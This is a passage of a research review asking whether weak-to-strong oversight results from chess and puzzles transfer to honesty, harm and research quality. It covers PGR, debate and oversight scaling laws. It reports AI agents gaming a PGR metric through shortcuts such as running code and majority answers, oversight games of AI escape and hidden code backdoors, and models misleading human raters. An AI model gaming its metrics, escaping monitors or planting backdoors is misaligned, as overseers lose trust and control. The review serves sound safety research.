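# Do weak-to-strong results from games and puzzles hold for honesty, harm and research quality?

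## Games with known answers and the oversight tasks they stand in for

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot reliably check. Developers steer language models partly by having people compare a model's answers, then training the model toward the ones they preferred. This works as long as those people can tell good work from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when they cannot, and gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer would mostly have to guess whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run and whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly.

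Remedies are also hard to test, because scoring an experiment requires correct answers, and nobody has those for work that nobody can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that researchers who cannot evaluate performance on the real task cannot directly measure whether training on an easier task has transferred to it. The open-source research group EleutherAI came to a similar view after running its own experiments. Even if a model happens to generalize as its trainers hoped, someone has to verify that, and ordinary human supervision is too unreliable to do so.

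*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes one way around the difficulty, a design called sandwiching. It uses a task that the model does better than typical people but worse than specialists. Non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. In the paper's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, and clinicians then judge whether they succeeded. However, such experiments are limited by the experts' own ability, and experts' time is expensive.

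Games remove that cap because a program can label positions that a grandmaster would get wrong, even if it can do nothing except play. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how the program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi beyond world-class level by playing against itself. It used almost the same design for all three, with only the input and output layers listed as needing to change. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses the chess engine Stockfish to provide labels, so no person has to judge a position. It scores simple evaluators, each built from ten chess patterns, by how often they prefer Stockfish's best continuation to a lower-rated one. A researcher can therefore have a weak supervisor, a stronger model and an answer key that is better than both.

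### What a game supplies

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes chess as a clean and fully observable testbed, with fixed rules and reliable evaluation by superhuman engines. Separating this description into four properties is useful because different oversight tasks lack different combinations of them.

Burns and colleagues print a chess puzzle as an example of their data. Black's queen can capture a rook on White's back rank. The move looks like a blunder because White's bishop can take the queen, but doing so opens a file the bishop was blocking, and Black's rook comes down it to give checkmate. The puzzle has *exact correctness* because there is a right move, and a program can find it and compare it with the model's answer. It has *full observability* because everything that bears on the answer is in the record of the game,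 and what either player was thinking is irrelevant. It has *fixed rules* because the way the pieces move doesn't change from year to year. It has *one agreed goal* because players and annotators all agree that checkmate wins.

Sudoku has the same four properties in a purer form. A well-made grid has exactly one completion, the printed digits are all the evidence, the rule about rows, columns and boxes doesn't change, and everyone agrees that a full grid that obeys the rule is a solution. A Sudoku solver also proves its answer. A chess engine can do that when it finds a forced mate, but its rating of a quiet middlegame position is only a very good estimate. We call any task with all four properties a rule-closed oracle domain, where the oracle is the program that gives the right answer. The standard case is chess with a strong engine.

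Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model's reporting what it believes, and they distinguish it from truthfulness, which concerns whether the report is true. A user might ask an assistant whether the code it has just written contains a security hole, and the assistant might reply that it knows of none. If an engineer later finds a hole, that shows the code was unsafe but not whether the assistant was honest. Its honesty depends on what it believed at the time, which cannot be read from the transcript. The task therefore lacks full observability and, as a result, exact correctness. The goal and the rules are clearer, since most people would accept that honesty means saying what one believes, even if they argue about omissions and white lies.

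In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a co-author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gives the example of judging whether a person came to harm somewhere in an AI agent's long run of actions. This task lacks all four properties. An agent told to cut a household's bills might, for example, cancel an insurance policy. Its log would record the cancellation but not what happened to the household afterward. Even with the complete story, two reviewers could disagree about whether exposure to a risk is a harm or becomes one only if the house burns down. The policies and laws that define harm for the company running the agent can also change.

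Research quality falls somewhere between. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on one model, which researchers had deliberately misaligned, reveals about whether a new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). No program can supply the answer. Some of the deciding evidence is the new model's conduct after release, when finding out could be very harmful, so observability is missing too. The rules of good evidence are open-ended, and whole fields have applied them badly. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to abandon it. The goal in the scheming example, a correct estimate, is fairly clear. Reviewers of a whole paper also weigh its importance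 and novelty, and they often value different things in those areas.

The literature often uses a coarser distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear criteria on which experts agree, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and a *fuzzy task* lacks them. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably label pictures of buses, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* for fuzzy tasks where human judgment is also systematically wrong, and they place much of alignment research in this category. Every rule-closed oracle domain is crisp, but many crisp tasks have no oracle. For example, mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is valid without having a program that produces proofs.

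In the same talk, Leike says that the truth about fuzzy questions is "out there somewhere" and that supervisors usually have only proxies for it. That description fits honesty better than harm. There is presumably a fact about what the assistant believed, but the two reviewers of the cancelled policy may have all the same facts and still disagree about harm.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues made oversight testable by using a weaker model in place of the human overseer. Their experiment has three training steps, which are easiest to follow in the chess puzzle example.

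1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on puzzles with the correct move supplied. This model becomes the *weak supervisor*. It then predicts the best move in puzzles it has not seen, and its predictions, right or wrong, serve as labels. In the chess experiment it trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the *strong student*, and it never sees the answer key.
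3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the larger model can do when nothing is wrong with its labels.

The three models then take the same test, in this case 5,000 more puzzles. An answer counts as right when it matches the *reference label*, the label that the experiment treats as correct. The reference label for a mate in two is indisputably correct, but in other tasks it may be one person's preference.

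It is not obvious that the student should beat its supervisor, because training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and a student that copied them perfectly would get exactly the supervisor's score. However, the large model already has much of the skill before this training starts (its pretraining text included chess games), so the labels may only need to indicate which skill to use. The outcome depends a good deal on *salience*, which is how readily the model's internal representations yield one concept rather than others that would fit the same labels. EleutherAI explains this in Bayesian terms: the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's flawed habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. When the student does beat its supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Burns and colleagues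 found it in nearly every setting they tried, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

To express the amount they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means no gain over the supervisor, and 1 means the student has reached the ceiling. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, PGR is very sensitive to small changes in the student's score. With the supervisor at 88% and the ceiling still at 90%, one percentage point changes the PGR by 0.5.

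PGR also needs reference labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. In a game, the oracle provides both sets. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these labels will not exist for work beyond human ability. Researchers still use PGR heavily because it turns a research problem into a number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on raising PGR, and they remark that this makes success gradable, unlike in most alignment research.

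Some papers report a percentage that looks like PGR but has a different zero point, so the two can't be compared without conversion. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which tested chess puzzles, science questions and mathematics, measures the student's gain over the same strong model before any training on the task. If the untrained strong model in the example above had scored 70%, the student would have recovered 5 points out of 20, or 25%. If it had scored 80%, weak supervision would have made it worse, and the result would be −50%, while PGR would still be 0.5. In the chess tests, every untrained model scored zero, so recovery is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling's.

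### Easy problems with correct labels

A related design keeps the labels correct and limits them to problems that people can handle. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means training on easy, reliably labeled problems and doing well on hard ones without training on their labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) did this with competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5, giving the model worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects and found that easy data usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement over the untrained model that hard data did. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), however, found only limited transfer from easy to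 hard or from hard to easy. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods of training on small problems helped with larger ones in the same format, but the gain was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in another format. This last result matters more here because going from chess to honesty changes much more than the format.

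The weak-to-strong experiment trains on labels that contain mistakes, while the easy-to-hard experiment trains on correct labels that cover only easy problems. A human supervising a very capable model would probably face both difficulties at once, labeling easy cases correctly but making mistakes on hard ones.

### What might carry over

A finding from a game *carries over* if it also holds on an oversight task. People who say that a chess result carries over to honesty could mean several things, and evidence for one of them often doesn't support the others.

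People who say that weak-to-strong results hold beyond games could mean that the effect stays about the same size. If the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5 on chess puzzles, they would expect about 0.5 on judgments of honesty. That is a lot to expect, because PGR depends on the models and data as well as the method.

A weaker claim is that the method that scored best in chess will also score best on the oversight tasks, even if the scores themselves differ. That would be enough for a researcher who only has to choose between methods. Wen and colleagues ran a small check of this kind with two methods their agents had developed on data about which chat replies people prefer. One also worked on checking mathematics and code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were poor there. A method from the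 same search gave no gain distinguishable from noise on Anthropic's production systems. The transfer from chat preferences to mathematics and code ran from a fuzzy task to crisp ones, the reverse of the direction at issue.

Failures can also carry over from games. A student that copies its supervisor's systematic mistakes in chess may also copy systematic mistakes in labels about harm. This could be true even if PGR in games did not predict results on other tasks.

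Last, the explanation of why a method works could carry over from games to honesty even if the method's success does not. Burns and colleagues have some early evidence that a student does better when its supervisor's errors are hard to imitate. This could be true for both chess and honesty, and the method could still succeed at chess and fail at honesty if the errors people make about honesty are easy to imitate.

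Some readers of the game experiments think the results are over-optimistic and that the same methods would recover less on honesty, harm or research quality. Others think the results are uninformative, because games have the properties whose absence makes oversight hard. A third group thinks they still set useful bounds on what a method could achieve outside the game.

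## Experiments that ran the same method on crisp and fuzzy tasks

If games make a method look better than it is, the method should recover more on a game than on a task whose labels people dispute. Few groups have run the same method on both. Burns and colleagues were the first, in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested on 22 standard language datasets, chess puzzles from the website Lichess, and comparisons from ChatGPT's training data, in which people marked the reply they preferred.

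Of these, only chess has correct answers fully determined by rules, and the preference data is the clearest fuzzy case. The language datasets include both kinds. Some contain science questions with textbook answers, while four come from an ethics collection, where one type of item asks whether someone's excuse is valid. Comparing results on the ethics and science datasets would have tested the effect of crispness with the same models and question format. But Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, for confidentiality, so readers can't make that comparison.

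### Plain training on weak labels

With plain training on the weak labels, PGR on the language tasks was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was far weaker than the student. PGR rose with the size of either the supervisor or the student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and passed 0.4 only when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. On the preference data, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when supervisor and student were similar in size.

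Results were worst overall on the preference data, which gives some support to the view that games are over-optimistic. But chess, the crispest of the three kinds of task, had worse results than the language tasks. It also did no better than the preference data when the supervisors were weakest, which is the case that most resembles the oversight problem.

PGR can also be positive when weak supervision has made the student worse than it was before. Burns and colleagues checked for this in chess by testing the larger models on the puzzles without fine-tuning. In some cases, a model did better without fine-tuning than after being fine-tuned with a much weaker supervisor.

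Nothing in the experiment suggests that the chess ceiling model played at a near-superhuman level. It was a language model fine-tuned on puzzles that people solve on Lichess, and the test counted only the first move of each solution. The chess games in its pretraining data came from players rated 1800 or higher, roughly strong club players and above, and included both good and bad moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* later found that language models played decently in positions like those they had probably trained on. In less familiar positions, their moves were much worse and more often illegal. The student in this experiment was not superhuman, even though a chess answer key can be, so the experiment did not test supervision of a superhuman player.

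### Three remedies, each for a different task

Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on plain training with *bootstrapping*, in which the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student. Alignment researchers have long hoped that people could align a model slightly more capable than themselves and use it to align the next. The chess experiment used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had leveled off under plain training.

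In preliminary tests, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on preference data. Burns and colleagues give the sensible explanation that plain training on chess worked across small gaps between models but failed across large ones, so several small steps were better than one big one. On language tasks and preference data, PGR did not fall as the gap widened, so splitting the gap gained little.

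The *auxiliary confidence loss* works on the labels themselves. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and this one has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the weak label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own answer)

The student's own answer is its current probability rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 but the student's own answer is yes. With α at 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8, so training pushes the student toward its own answer and away from the supervisor's label.

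This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training with smaller students. The method also depends on the format of the task. To round the student's probabilities, Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch came out as yes, which made sense because they had balanced their datasets. They say balancing is practical only when a task has few possible answers, and a chess position often has dozens of legal moves. Somebody screening an agent's actions for harm would have only two possible answers but would not know in advance what share of the actions are harmful. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating such shares from the weak supervisor's own predictions, which reintroduces the supervisor's errors.

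On the preference data, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, good and bad alike, before showing it any weak labels. They hoped this would make the quality of replies more salient to the student. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on the correct labels peaked, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, comparable with chess and the language tasks. A real overseer could not use that stopping rule because it would not have the correct labels. Still, the result suggests that the original PGR of 0.1 was partly due to the training procedure and not a fixed property of fuzzy data.

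Some findings held in more than one domain. In both chess and language tasks, training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were very bad, around 60% correct, and stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% correct. In all three domains, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often. These patterns in how students respond to labels carried over better than the remedies did.

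Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization by training models on correct labels for easy problems only. In chess, they used puzzles that people find easy, with cutoffs between 800 and 1300 on Lichess's difficulty scale. The models improved on average, often up to difficulty 1500 or beyond, but on puzzles above 2000 they did no better than with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, where GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, training on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well. That may be partly because GPT-4's noisy rankings let some hard questions into the easy set. Even so, chess again gave the more discouraging result.

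### A search on preferences, tested on mathematics and code

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues returned to the comparison with a design that avoids one difficulty in the older one. All three tasks require a yes-or-no judgment: whether people preferred one chat reply to another, whether a math solution is correct, and whether a program is correct. Every task used the same two small open models, a weak supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion.

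Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat preferences. Most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing findings, and reached 0.97.

This result is evidence against the idea that fuzzy labels put a low limit on weak-to-strong generalization. But a PGR of 0.97 means the student nearly matched a model trained on the annotators' recorded preferences, and it doesn't measure whether those preferences were right. The agents also received a PGR score for each method they submitted, so they could improve their methods against an answer key even though the task was fuzzy.

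Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports scores for the two methods that the researchers moved to mathematics and code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was about double the best result from a method people had tuned. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. The best method did almost equally well on preferences and mathematics but about half as well on code. Since a program can check both mathematics and code, the gap between them suggests that crispness did not determine the scores.

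The method that showed no clear gain on Anthropic's production systems was a different one, which scored 0.78 on the chat preferences. It starts by asking the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders. From these answers and the weak labels it estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of example. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the estimate twice using the student's own predictions. The production test used data about which chat replies are helpful and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls the method tested there the agents' most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as this one, not the one that scored 0.97.)

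Wen and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where Sonnet 4's forced choices between replies were too weak a signal to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking would help. This method failed to improve results when it was moved from one set of chat preferences to another, while the best method still worked when it was moved from preferences to mathematics. Changing the model and dataset can evidently matter as much as changing from a fuzzy task to a crisp one.

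Another of the agents' methods scored 0.93 on the chat preferences, partly by checking the student for consistency. If the student gives the first reply a 70% chance of being better, it should give the new first reply 30% when the two swap places. The method rewards students that pass this check and are confident in their answers, and it needs no labels. Its success depended partly on the form of the task, because the check can't be used on a task that doesn't compare two things, such as choosing a chess move.

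### Shortcuts that exist only where answers can be checked

Wen and colleagues had mathematics and code available, but they ran their search on chat preferences because their agents kept finding ways to get the mathematics and code labels without any weak-to-strong learning.

In mathematics, the dataset contained many attempted solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer was often right. An agent could ignore the weak supervisor and mark solutions as correct if they reached that answer. In code, the agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both tricks produce a high PGR without using the supervisor's labels or eliciting the strong student's abilities.

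The usual safeguard, a second test set from a different source, did not catch the shortcuts that relied on patterns in the data, because the new problems had the same patterns. The researchers had already removed some giveaways, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. The agents also learned to group programs by which language model had probably written them, then guess based on how often each group had been correct. This shortcut comes from how the dataset was built and could also affect a fuzzy task, whereas running the program works only because the task has an objective check that the method can reach.

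Games have the same weakness, since an agent trying to raise PGR on chess puzzles could install a chess engine and copy its moves. Experimenters can forbid this only if they think of it, and Wen and colleagues say that none of them predicted the tricks their agents used. Experimenters therefore need an extra check that a high score on a crisp task came from weak supervision. No such program exists for honesty or research quality, so a score gained this way would not carry over to those tasks.

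### From Nim to deception games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for regularities in oversight without training anyone on weak labels. They set up contests between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a usually more capable opponent, which they call Houdini. From the results they gave each model two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. These are Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one:

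chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini rating − Guard rating) / 400))

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They hypothesized that the game rating would be flat below the level of general ability needed to play the game, climb in a straight line above it, and go flat again once no better play was possible.

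They validated this on a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three parts of the curve, with some scatter among the less capable models. The researchers suspect that Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like in a chatbot, not just its ability.

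The four oversight games were less clear-cut. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them before they are eliminated. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its developer, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third language model narrates events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

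| Game | What decides the result | Who gains from greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Whether the judge picks the answer in the key | The judge; debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Fixed rules for voting and elimination | Both, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Software tests, then the Guard's verdict | Both, the attacker more | 10.0% |
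| Wargames | The narrator's judgment | The monitor; the escaping AI stays roughly level | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the steps' success rates together and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. They had to extend their fitted lines to get these figures, because the tested models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The rates fall further for stronger systems, and in their blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they put the success rate close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

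The Nim pattern held only loosely. Some ratings rose in a straight line and others stayed flat, and both shapes are parts of the three-part curve. But a curve that flexible can fit most steady trends, and Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose how many of its parts to use in each game. The Nim results also did not show which side would gain more from greater ability, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Even within Debate, judges improved with general ability on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth, though all four had answer keys. With only 20 questions from each set, some of that difference may be noise.

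The success rates don't follow crispness either. Backdoor Code is the most checkable of the four games, since tests show whether the program still works and whether the flaw is real. Yet its rate is almost the same as that of Wargames, where a language model makes up the events and decides the winner. Which side the game favors seems to matter more. In Wargames the AI escapes often to begin with, so the monitor starts far behind. In Backdoor Code the Guard starts ahead, but Houdini improves faster. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but each working backdoor was no harder to detect, so Houdini's improvement is less worrying than it sounds.

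### Debate when the task stays the same

More recent work on debate shows how much results can vary on the same task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model proposed a solution and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all of which a program can grade.

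They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 14 and 15.7 points for the two pairs of models that worked on the puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the score by 14 points for one pair (7.3 with a simpler prompt) and made no detectable difference for the other two. All three programming pairs had the same oracle, so crispness can't explain why only one benefited.

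Elasky and colleagues traced the split to the models. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement as testimony without checking it. The researchers are cautious about this explanation because it rests on five pairs, and they say its transfer to fuzzier tasks is still a hypothesis.

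Earlier debate experiments suggest that results also depend on whether the judge can see the evidence. Debate did well on reading questions when only the debaters could see the passage, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Games are convenient partly because everything is visible, so experiments on them may underestimate debate. Debate's advantage with hidden evidence helps oversight only if some debater can see that evidence and show it to the judge. Debaters can't quote a model's beliefs the way they can quote a passage.

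Results also depend on who judges the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models do the same. All its questions had verifiable answers, and the model judges got about one in five wrong even when the experimenters had not first given them a belief to overcome. There is little evidence about debate on fuzzy tasks because, according to the paper, existing experiments mostly use questions with known answers. The one exception it identifies measured how persuasive debaters were, relative to the debaters' own prior beliefs, not whether judges reached better conclusions.

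Work on training has the same gap. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used one set of science questions to train a classifier that predicts whether a strong model can answer a question correctly. The classifier partly carried over to reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. This is useful evidence of transfer between subjects, but all of these datasets have answer keys.

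### What crispness does and doesn't explain

Crispness alone does not explain how these results rank. In the 2023 results, preferences ranked last and chess ranked below the language tasks. In the 2026 results, code ranked last and preferences ranked first. But none of the experiments varied only crispness, and at least three other differences could explain the rankings.

Task format could explain much of why chess looked different from the language tasks in the 2023 experiment. The model had to write out a chess move, so guessing would almost never succeed, while guessing on the balanced language tasks would be right half the time. There are also dozens of possible wrong chess moves but only one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Format is not the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues removed this difference in format and still found a large difference between mathematics and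 code.

The GPT-4 models had seen chess games in pretraining, and probably science questions much like those in the tests. Burns and colleagues think this could make their results too optimistic, because abilities a model has seen people display may be easier to bring out than abilities it developed by itself. To avoid this problem, they used an old image classifier to supervise two newer vision models that had learned from unlabeled images. The PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require a model to have seen labeled examples in pretraining. However, this test only involved recognizing objects in photographs, which is very different from judging honesty or harm.

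Results also depend on the size of the capability gap between supervisor and student, which compute measures poorly. Two models can be far apart at chess and nearly equal at predicting which reply people will prefer. PGR on chess fell from above 0.4 to almost zero as the gap widened, so chess can look better or worse than preferences depending on the pair of models. Wen and colleagues used a single pair, so their 0.97 gives no information about what would happen with a student hundreds of times larger than its supervisor.

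These confounds make it hard to say how much any one property of a task contributes. They are a weaker reason to discount the differences in results when choosing a method based on a game, because the real oversight task will also differ from the game in format, training data and the gap between the weak and strong models. A researcher who relied on the chess results in 2023 would have picked bootstrapping, which would have gained nothing on the preference data.

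## Mistakes in the labels, and how exact answers hide them

Wrong labels can distort the scores in a weak-to-strong experiment if they are in the answer key, and can teach the student mistakes if they are in the training data. Games avoid the first problem and let researchers measure the second exactly, which makes it easy to forget that both will be present in tasks where nobody has a reliable source of correct answers.

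### Scoring against a faulty answer key

Suppose that a fraction e of the reference labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, and that these errors fall at random, as often on questions a model gets right as on questions it gets wrong. A model with true accuracy a agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

All three scores in the PGR formula change in this way. Subtracting one score from another removes the e at the front, and dividing one difference by the other cancels the factor (1 − 2e):

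measured PGR = (1 − 2e)(student − weak) / [(1 − 2e)(ceiling − weak)] = true PGR

Suppose a supervisor, student and ceiling model have true scores of 60, 75 and 90, and one reference label in five is wrong. The measured scores become 56, 65 and 74. The student then closes 9 points of an 18-point gap instead of 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is still 0.5.

Random errors don't make a method look better or worse than it is, but they do make the PGR less precise. The gap between supervisor and ceiling has shrunk from 30 points to 18, while the chance variation from the choice of test questions is about as large as before. An experiment would need nearly three times as many questions to measure the PGR equally well. If 40% of the key were wrong, the gap would be 6 points and the experiment would need about 25 times as many. Random errors could also lower the ceiling itself, because the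 ceiling model trains on reference labels, but with enough training data the errors should mostly average out.

The cancellation fails when the key and the supervisor make the same mistakes. For example, a reply might cite an impressive but irrelevant study and fool both the supervisor and the annotator who wrote the key. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the key is wrong on 20 of those 40 and nowhere else. The supervisor agrees with the key on the 60 questions it gets right and on the 20 that both get wrong, so its measured score is 80.

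The student is right on 75 questions, including 10 of the 20 where the key is wrong. It gets no credit for those 10, but it does get credit for the other 10, where it repeats the key's mistake. Adding the 65 remaining questions that it gets right gives a measured score of 75. If the ceiling model agrees with the key on 90 questions, then

measured PGR = (75 − 80) / (90 − 80) = −0.5

The student answers 15 more questions correctly than its supervisor, yet its PGR is negative. A student that repeated all 20 of the key's mistakes could do much better on paper:

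| Model | Questions truly right | Agreement with the key | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Student that corrects half of the shared mistakes | 75 | 75 | −0.5 |
| Student that repeats all of the shared mistakes | 70 | 90 | 1 |
| Ceiling model | 70 to 90 | 90 | 1 |

A researcher choosing between the two students by PGR would pick the worse one, and a larger test would only make them more confident in that choice. The ceiling's score may also be wrong, because the ceiling model learned from labels with the same faults. If it picked up all 20 mistakes, its true score is only 70, lower than the first student's.

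Keys and supervisors seem most likely to share mistakes when a language model writes the key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure was about the same without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from older research on other questions. A surprising event also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

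Stockfish is very unlikely to make the same mistakes as a small language model, so shared mistakes don't distort PGR on chess puzzles. They might distort the PGR of 0.97 that the AI agents reached on chat preferences.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Wrong labels in training data do less harm when they are scattered. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* with games between weak chess players. They trained small language models from scratch to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and the result but no evaluation of either. The models trained on the 1000 and 1300 groups both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability.

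Playing the most probable move works like taking a vote among the players the model learned from. Suppose ten weak players meet the same position, four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. The best move still gets the most votes, even though most of the players missed it. When the models instead chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, they did not surpass the players they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that chooses moves this way can't beat the best of its teachers.

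If all six players had made the same mistake, the vote would have chosen it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Correlated errors may explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on less varied data did not improve on that data.

People who judge AI output often make the same mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers because the answers are assertive, flattering or long. A tired reviewer with three minutes per answer will probably rely on these cues even more. A small chess model overlooks a bishop because it lacks skill, and its oversights depend on details of the position that may be hard to predict. A preference for long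 answers is very easy to predict, and a strong model could learn it from a modest number of labels.

Theoretical work also distinguishes noise from bias. According to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a student that matches its teacher's outputs can smooth out noise in the original data, but it inherits the teacher's systematic errors even when data is abundant. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reached a similar result for linear regression, where the student filters out random variation in the teacher's labels but the teacher's blind spots limit what it can learn.

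Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out where the improvement stops in a simplified model of training. Let d be the distance between the student's current parameters and the correct ones. Near the correct parameters, training on weak labels pulls the student toward them with a strength of at least

μd² − φd

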